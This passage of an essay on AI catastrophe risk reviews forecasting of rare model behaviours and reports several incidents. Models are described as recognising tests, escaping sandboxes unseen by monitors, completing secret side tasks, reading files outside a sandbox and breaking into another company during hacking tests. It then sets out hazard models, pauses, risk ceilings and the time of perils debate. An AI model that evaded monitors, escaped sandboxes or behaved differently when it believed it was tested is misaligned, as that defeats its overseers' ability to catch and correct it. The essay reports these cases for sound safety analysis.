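*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks in advance. A model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Two queries that both led to a refusal in testing may therefore carry very different risks. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by repeating the query many times or, for a specific output, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

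A few queries usually account for much of the total risk, so the method concentrates on the worst ones. It takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and looks at how the worst value grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of Q(n) often follows a power law, which means that

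−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that the tester estimates from those ten queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^(−6)), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^(−4)). The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent shrinks to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the dangerous answer about once in every 60 attempts, although the highest probability found in the test was one in 10,000.

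The survival formula then gives the total risk, using each query's elicitation probability as its hazard. The total can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A small test underestimates the average hazard per query because it usually misses the worst queries, but in this model the true average doesn't rise with scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, models and deployment sizes, 72 percent did. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst. Underestimates are the more dangerous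 error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

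The method would help developers find rare failures before their users do, but it is too imprecise for the halving test. If use grows 3.8-fold a year, a tenfold error is as large as 20 months of growth. Its longest forecasts also covered deployments only a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked the forecasts on that scale.

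The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers, but attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. And the tester has to know which behaviour to look for, which is possible for chemical instructions but harder for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

### Models that suspect a test

All these figures are reliable only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, and current models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. Anthropic looks for these signs in what a model writes and in its internal activity, which tools can partly decode. A judge then scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10 on how strongly it shows the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears to have affected something the model did. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for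 Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in the institute's test. Considering the possibility is less serious than acting on it, so this percentage measures something different from how often a model does so.

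cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that awareness affected 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and that Mythos 5.2 always behaved well in those. Its 3.1 percent failure rate would then come entirely from the other 57 percent of scenarios, where the rate would be 5.4 percent. That would still be far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. But if the model had recognised 96 percent of the scenarios and always behaved well in them, its failure rate in the rest would be 78 percent, and the improvement would be an illusion. These are worst cases, and awareness may have changed nothing. Without the missing measurement, though, outsiders can't tell how much of the thirteenfold fall would carry over to real use.

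Visible reasoning used to give some protection against this problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. The institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing the steps down, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to go undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5.1 was better in some tests than any other model at completing a secret side task unnoticed.

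If monitoring gets worse, the measured failure rate can fall while behaviour stays the same. For example, if a monitor caught 90 percent of failures in one model and 45 percent in the next, the measured rate would halve even if both models failed equally often. Better monitoring would raise the measured rate and could hide a real improvement. A trend in detected failures is therefore hard to interpret unless developers also measure how many failures their monitors miss, for example by planting known failures and counting how many are caught.

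### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

The hazard per deployment is the probability that a model misbehaves in some way multiplied by the probability that such misbehaviour leads to a catastrophe. Tests give rough estimates of the first probability. Nobody can estimate the second from experience, because AI has never caused a catastrophe. A thirteenfold fall in sandbox escapes would cut the hazard from escapes thirteenfold only if each remaining escape were no more likely to lead to a catastrophe than before.

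The misbehaviour developers have recorded may also be the wrong kind for judging catastrophe risk. Anthropic says that when Fable 5.1 got around restrictions, it was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing goals of its own. A fall in this overeagerness is good evidence that developers can correct it, but the training that reduces it might do nothing about a model that hid its intentions. Such a model would have little reason to reveal itself by stealing a password in a test.

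Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. This argument doesn't depend on extrapolating a failure rate, but it does rely partly on experience with earlier models. The report lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If either is true, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

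Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes its final risk judgments on "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but doubts it would catch a sudden jump in a model's ability.

Optimists can reply, with good reason, that precursors are becoming rarer and that people are catching them while they are still minor. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic found that some of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded models for guessing passwords, and removed them from later training. It also added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit. The failures so far have harmed some organisations, but all have been survivable, and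 developers have been able to correct their causes.

It is less clear that people are catching them early. Outside testers, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught the recent incidents described in its September card. During testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners noticed the model using a security hole to read files outside its sandbox. The partner investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had already used the same hole.

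## Do more capable models bring back risk that earlier deployments had removed?

An airline can fly one type of plane for thirty years, and what investigators learn from each accident makes that type safer. AI developers, however, replace their best models every few months. Lessons from an old model still apply when a new one does the same work, but they may not cover the things that only the new model can do, some of which are dangerous.

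### What a new model does not inherit

In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training had had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, which became known only after the break-in. A model too weak to break into another company could not have caused this incident, however badly it behaved. Safe deployments of weaker models were therefore poor evidence that it would not happen, no matter how many there were.

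Training a new model can create faults that the old one didn't have, and it can make an old fault dangerous. For example, a tendency to get around restrictions is only a nuisance when a model can barely use a computer, but it becomes a serious threat when a model can take over a network. People also give more capable models more important work and access to more systems. So the safety record of earlier models only partly applies to each new release.

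Even a partial restart matters a great deal in the long run. Suppose developers learn enough during each model's use to halve the hazard three times, an eightfold reduction. If all the lessons carry over, the next model starts with three halvings and ends with six. If only half carry over to each new model, the next one starts with one and a half and ends with four and a half. The table continues this invented example.

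| Models so far | Total reduction if all lessons carry over | Total reduction if half are lost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 | 64-fold | 23-fold |
| 3 | 512-fold | 38-fold |
| 4 | 4,096-fold | 49-fold |
| 10 | about a billionfold | 64-fold |

In the last column the reduction levels off at 64-fold, because by then each new model loses as much protection as its developers add. The hazard per deployment stops falling, so total risk grows in proportion to use and the halving test fails. This happens even though developers learn as fast as in the middle column and the calculation leaves out any new danger that comes with greater ability.

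### What carries over

Much of what developers learn is not specific to one model. Gan describes safety knowledge as methods for aligning, interpreting and testing models, and a good method may work on many of them. Software that confines a model or monitors its actions can also stay in use after the model is replaced. Anthropic's sandbox tests give some support for this. After a correction brought the rate of escapes down from 39 percent, it stayed at about 3 percent from September to November, although the November model was more capable. The correction seems to have kept working on the newer model.

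What institutions learn from overseeing one model also helps them oversee the next. An auditor who has learned how to inspect an AI company does not have to start again when the company trains a new model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that governments try out moderate limits on AI development now, partly to learn how to impose stricter limits later.

More capable models may be more dangerous, but they may also help people learn to control the danger faster. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that safety researchers can get much more done with the help of current models than they could a few years earlier.

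However, developers might offset some of the extra safety by taking more risks. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A selfish actor may accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so if a technique makes deployment somewhat safer, such an actor might deploy when it would otherwise have waited.

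Both sides make valid points, but examples alone can't settle whether more capable models bring back risk. That depends on how much danger a given increase in capability adds compared with how much protection developers gain in the same time.

### State hazard and step hazard

Part of the danger of a new capability comes from reaching it and part from living with it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls these step risk and state risk. (Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".) EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, the cumulative chance of an impact grows every year. Step risk comes from the change itself and generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes.

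For AI, state hazard builds up the longer models run, because they may act against their developers' intentions and have more opportunities to do so over time. Step hazard arises when developers train a stronger model, because nobody yet knows its properties.

Whether delay helps depends on the balance between state risk and step risk. If most of the danger is in the step, waiting adds little risk and gives people time to prepare. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, in large part because he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If most of the danger is in the state, each month of delay adds risk, and delay is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime.

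### Gan's equation

Gan combines the two hazards and safety knowledge in one equation:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and speed is how fast F is rising. At that capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by speed gives the step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan scales so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard.

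Greater capability brings back risk through h and k, and learning removes it through S. In Gan's baseline, all knowledge carries over to stronger models.

The capability scale runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses the top human experts at virtually all mental work. Researchers call the time between them a *takeoff*. As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Gan scales h and k to match that probability, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. He assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the scale.

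Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard about every eight months. The table shows the results of Gan's formulas at full speed.

| Month | Capability | Monthly hazard rate without safety knowledge | Share removed by knowledge | Remaining monthly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 40% | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 64% | 0.035 |
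| 15 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.10 |
| 18 | 1 | 5.6 | 79% | 1.2 |

Over the 18 months, learning makes a model of any given capability almost five times safer, but higher capability and its faster growth make the danger about 1,200 times greater. If the final hazard rate of 1.2 per month lasted for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent.

In this scenario, more capable models bring back far more risk than learning removes. But this result follows from the scenario's assumptions. Nobody has observed how hazard rises with capability, and a forecaster who thought 75 percent was much too high would scale down every figure in the table. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for outcomes of this kind.

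### Buying safety early

Developers can learn faster by giving safety research more of their computing power. In Gan's baseline, half of all computing power goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

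Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what happens if customers give up some of their compute to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. If safety gets a constant 14.8 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the developer instead gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, the chance falls to 51 percent. Customers lose the same amount of service under both plans, about 2.1 months' worth of average service over the takeoff.

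Early spending works better because knowledge gained in the first month protects every later model. It also requires less sacrifice, since the developer has less compute at the start and customers lose less when models are less useful. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same plan reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by about half.

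Spending early has an advantage only if the lessons from the first models carry over to later ones. If those lessons lost most of their value by the end, when most of the danger comes, spending later would be better.

### Per month or per copy?

Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, but his hazard equation doesn't include it. State hazard depends only on how capable the model is and how long people run it, so a month with a million running copies has the same state hazard as a month with one.

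It is reasonable to assume that extra copies of a model add little risk if the danger comes from a flaw that all copies share. That assumption is too optimistic if copies can fail independently, or if each new user might misuse the model. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and where it lies affects whether learning can keep up with growing deployment.

If doubling compute doubled the number of copies running, and each copy had its own chance of failing, state hazard would be proportional to compute. It would then rise even if capability stayed fixed. With the rest of Gan's baseline unchanged, learning would reduce the hazard per copy to 59.7 percent of its earlier level in six months, while the number of copies doubled. Total state hazard would therefore rise by about 19 percent (2 × 0.597 ≈ 1.19) every six months, doubling about every two years.

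This fails the halving test because the hazard per copy falls by only 40 percent with each doubling of use, a learning exponent of about 0.75. To break even, safety knowledge would have to grow by 0.116 a month instead of 0.086. In Gan's model, that would take about 14 percent of compute, nearly three times the baseline share.

The calculation assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. That may be too pessimistic, because 5 percent of a growing total allows more and more experiments. If the half of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the amount, learning would catch up after about nine months, and state hazard would then start to fall. So a developer whose use is growing quickly needs its safety research to benefit from that growth.

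### What a pause does

If developers stop increasing capability, step hazard stops at once, while state hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows. Gan's figure of 0.086 comes from a calculation about such a pause. The AI Futures Project supposes that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff.

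A year of learning at 0.086 a month reduces all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been, so the cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds only 0.02, because the first model's state hazard is 0.0024 a month. The total is 0.51, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the pause at the start never ended and learning continued at the same rate, state hazard would fall toward zero and add up to less than 0.03. If the stop came at the top of the scale instead, where state hazard is about 0.6 a month, the total would be almost 7 even with the same steady learning, and catastrophe would be practically certain. Gan's baseline avoids this by assuming that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because a very capable AI that people still control could help align its successors.

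Delay therefore becomes less valuable as capability rises. In Gan's scenario, a short pause with safety research at its usual level reduces risk if it starts before about month 16. After that, pausing adds more risk than it removes, because the model is too dangerous to keep running and too little of the takeoff remains to protect.

The effect of a pause also depends on how developers use their compute. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to use all of it to serve customers. In Gan's model, learning would continue at half its usual speed during such a pause. If the compute freed from capability research went to safety instead, learning would run at about twice its usual speed. The table compares these two uses of compute after a year. The last column assumes, unlike Gan, that state hazard is proportional to the compute serving customers.

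| Use of compute during the pause | State hazard after a year, as a multiple of its level before the pause | The same, if it grows with customers' compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If copies fail independently, a pause that devotes every chip to serving customers could make the world more dangerous while it lasts. The AI Futures Project presents this option as a stopgap that is easy to enforce, because nobody has to distinguish safety research from capability research. That advantage matters for a pause of a few weeks or months, but less for one that lasts a year.

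Another worry is that developers will use compute accumulated during a pause to advance very fast when it ends. In Gan's equation, speed alone does not add risk, because step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how quickly. Faster progress also reduces state hazard by shortening the time at each level. A year-long pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learned from it. But if hurried steps are more dangerous than slow ones, as seems plausible, the catch-up could add risk instead.

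### When to pause, and who would do it

Gan finds that a year's pause is most useful if it starts immediately, provided all lessons carry over. If developers also moved their capability research compute to safety during that year, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the knowledge is lost during the takeoff, and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then would make little difference, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

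Bostrom concludes in a 2026 paper that, under many assumptions, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). He accepts more risk than someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, because he is weighing the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if superintelligence comes too late to help them.

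A single company that slows down gives up its lead and gains much less safety than a common rule would bring. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the takeoff in 18 months. If they coordinated to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The risk falls so low because, in the model, learning continues at a constant rate for almost six years and none of it is lost.

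Slowing down can also increase risk if safety research is ineffective. In another of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If nobody learned anything useful in the extra year, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each model for longer.

Countries face the same difficulty as companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Its longer-term proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is for the United States and China to pause together from 2035 to 2040, which Semafor describes as a way to allow safer development. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that compute keeps growing during such a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheated could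 overtake the other. In his illustrative example, the two countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Joint safety research that each could verify would extend this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring to about 32. All of these are well short of five years.

### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

A government could also limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and that the government cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because a single failure would be irreversible. A company could still advance if it could make a strong case that this was safe, and the cap would give it a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

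The 1 percent figure comes from the same example as the 75. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies, each with a risk of 1 percent a month, together reach in 17 months. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for longer, it would add up as follows.

| Time at the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe from one company | From three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
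| 2 years | 21% | 51% |
| 5 years | 45% | 83% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% |

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a limit of one percent a month, or about one in 73,000 per hour, is enormously high. It compares this with the American standard for airliners, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group argues that even the one-percent limit could be extremely hard to meet during an AI takeoff, when everything changes quickly.

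If a company's use grows tenfold a year, it has to make each use ten times safer every year to stay at a constant ceiling. That only meets the break-even condition, so the total risk still grows without limit. Each additional company also adds another 1 percent. To keep the total bounded, the ceiling would have to fall over time. If it halved every year, three companies would each have to start at about 0.15 percent a month to keep the chance of catastrophe for all time below 10 percent.

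The proposal's defenders can fairly reply that the ceiling is meant for a short, dangerous period, and that actual risk would be below it most of the time. Gan uses a slightly higher ceiling, 1.6 percent per company. Risk that stayed at this ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. But in his model, a developer that spends the first year entirely on safety research, then puts all its spare compute into safety while it advances, reaches the ceiling only at the end. Its total risk is 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than he assumes.

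*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes limits on risk as more principled than limits on capability but harder to apply. Assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, while the companies they assess pressed them for a lower estimate. The AI Futures Project names that pressure as a weakness of its own proposal and adds that a government could misuse such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

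### The number nobody has measured

All these results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and nobody has measured that in units of hazard. The 0.086 in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about regulation, which Gan treated as a pause. Staying under his ceiling takes 12 months of delay at that value, 25 if the true value is half as large, and 52 if it is a quarter as large.

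Tests of current models do not narrow the range much. The sandbox escape rate of Anthropic's Mythos models fell from 39 to 3.1 percent in five months. If catastrophe risk had fallen in proportion, safety knowledge would have grown by about 0.5 a month, six times Gan's figure. But a persistent attacker eventually succeeded against Anthropic's Fable models in 39 of 40 coding scenarios, and three months later still succeeded in 36 of 40. By the same calculation, safety knowledge would have grown by only about 0.03 a month, a third of Gan's figure. Either test could be a poor guide to catastrophe risk, and both results combine the effect of better safety methods with any danger added by the newer model's abilities. To separate these effects, researchers would have to apply the same safety methods to models of different capability and measure how much protection each method loses as capability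 rises.

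## Is the present a temporary period of high risk?

Gan's calculations stop at the end of the takeoff because he assumes the danger ends there. Many people make a similar assumption about existential risk as a whole, which includes nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. They think the risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if people get through the next few decades or centuries. This is the *time of perils hypothesis*, and EA Forum's *Time of perils* collects some of the debate about it.

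### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined many planets on which civilisations discover science and soon build things that could destroy them. Some set limits on what they do and survive this period, while others perish. Sagan thought people were in danger because their power was growing faster than their wisdom.

A great deal might depend on surviving this period. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Toby Ord developed the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that coming from AI whose goals conflict with people's. He estimated the risk from natural causes, such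 as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only one in 10,000 over a century.

If Ord's one-in-six chance of catastrophe applied to every century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a one-in-80-million chance of surviving a hundred. The time of perils hypothesis is the convergent case applied to all existential risk, since the total stays finite only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that if risk is high now, humanity can have a long future only if the high risk is temporary. But this doesn't make the hypothesis more likely, because humanity may not have a long future.

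In practice, the hazard would not have to reach zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, which is low enough to allow a very long future.

### Why the danger might end

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop dangerous pathogens, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the cold that followed. Local production would make it easier to rebuild after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned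 AI. Advanced technology could also make good policies permanent, for example through AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement. Suppose that each century has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of reaching lasting safety, and an 80 percent chance of neither. The two outcomes are equally likely to come first, so humanity has a 50 percent chance of reaching safety. If people halved the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent a century, that chance would rise to two-thirds. Total risk is bounded here even though nobody knows when the danger will end. However, the stable arrangement could be a tyranny that used the same AI police to stay in power forever, which might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

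For AI, the most important item on the list is the claim that an aligned system would protect people from later, misaligned ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would solve humanity's existential threats. If they are right, safety lessons would not have to reach every developer, because a more powerful system could stop a careless developer's model. But somebody has to build and align that protective system first, and Yudkowsky thinks the alignment will probably fail.

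### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on any particular invention. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through each level once, so faster progress shortens the time people spend at each level. For example, a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year that lasts a century adds 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, which means a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. If people pass through it twice as fast, the chance falls to 22 percent.

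In this model, faster technological progress can raise near-term risk, because people reach dangerous technology sooner, but it never raises the total. It reduces the total if that is finite, and if it is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays at its present level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

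This doesn't explain why advanced technology would be safer. Their second model gives an economic reason. Let A be the most that society could consume with its current technology, and let x be the share that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β,

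where α measures how much technology adds to the danger and β measures how much sacrifices reduce it. They assume that β is greater than α, so that a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because it needs what it consumes and has less to lose. Its hazard rate rises with technology. As people become richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare, while the lives they would lose in a catastrophe become more valuable to them. Eventually they start to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first rises with income and then declines.

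Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to give humanity that chance. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with economists' usual estimates.

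Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024, peaks at about 0.18 percent around 2049 and then declines. Under their formula, it eventually halves only about every 170 years, so this time of perils lasts for centuries. The chance of surviving forever, counted from 2024, is about 65 percent. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years' growth would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. They chose the present level of risk and the approximate date of the peak as inputs, so the simulation illustrates the argument rather than testing it.

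### When faster progress makes catastrophe certain

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own conclusion. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1+t)^k, where t is time in years, while separate safety measures divide the danger by (1+t)^2. The hazard rate is then proportional to

(1+t)^k × (1+t)^(−2) = (1+t)^(k−2).

Adding this up over all time gives 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinity if k is 1 or more. A larger k means faster technological progress, so speeding up progress can make a finite total infinite.

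Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. With k = 0.5, the hazard summed over all time is 0.02, which gives about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. With k = 1.5, the hazard still falls every year and after a century is a tenth of what it was, but it falls too slowly to keep the total bounded. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 1,270 years and is eventually certain.

Unlike in the earlier models, safety measures here improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. That may describe AI quite well if laws, treaties and careful testing take years while new AI systems arrive every few months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people would normally do more to reduce danger as it grew, so slowing technology would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time. They acknowledge that their main results assume the best possible policy, and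 cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from it.

### If each new experiment is dangerous

The case for speed is also weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it, as with the step hazard of training a new AI model. Suppose safety spending stays fixed and the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ.

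If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total hazard, as in Gan's model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard but only halves the number of years, so the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by about 29 percent. Stopping altogether is always safest here, because without new experiments there is no new risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if society is already spending the optimal amount on safety, faster progress can reduce total catastrophe risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This is partly because their model lets one safety measure cover many experiments at once. For example, the same wastewater monitoring for new diseases can cover one laboratory or fifty, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI has both kinds of measure. A better method for detecting deception could protect every model, but each new model needs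 its own tests.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad is the hypothesis's most detailed critic. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called it "probably false". In the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he argues more cautiously that it is not well supported. He challenges the combined beliefs that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically more important than addressing problems such as poverty. He argues that the first belief undermines the second unless the danger will soon end.

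He starts with a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

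Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. They raise the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If they survive, this century and all later ones are together worth v/r, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v. A 10 percent reduction is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 0.2 percent. When the risk is higher, the same fractional reduction adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

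Thorstad shows that this result is hard to avoid. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth half as much as this century when the risk per century is 20 percent, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2 percent. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, cutting a 20 percent risk by 90 percent in every future century would gain only 45 centuries.

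### How short, and how safe afterwards?

These results change if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 percent a century for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level, reducing the present risk gives people a better chance of reaching a very long future. The table gives Thorstad's figures for a 10 percent reduction in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life.

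| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the time after it is very safe. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

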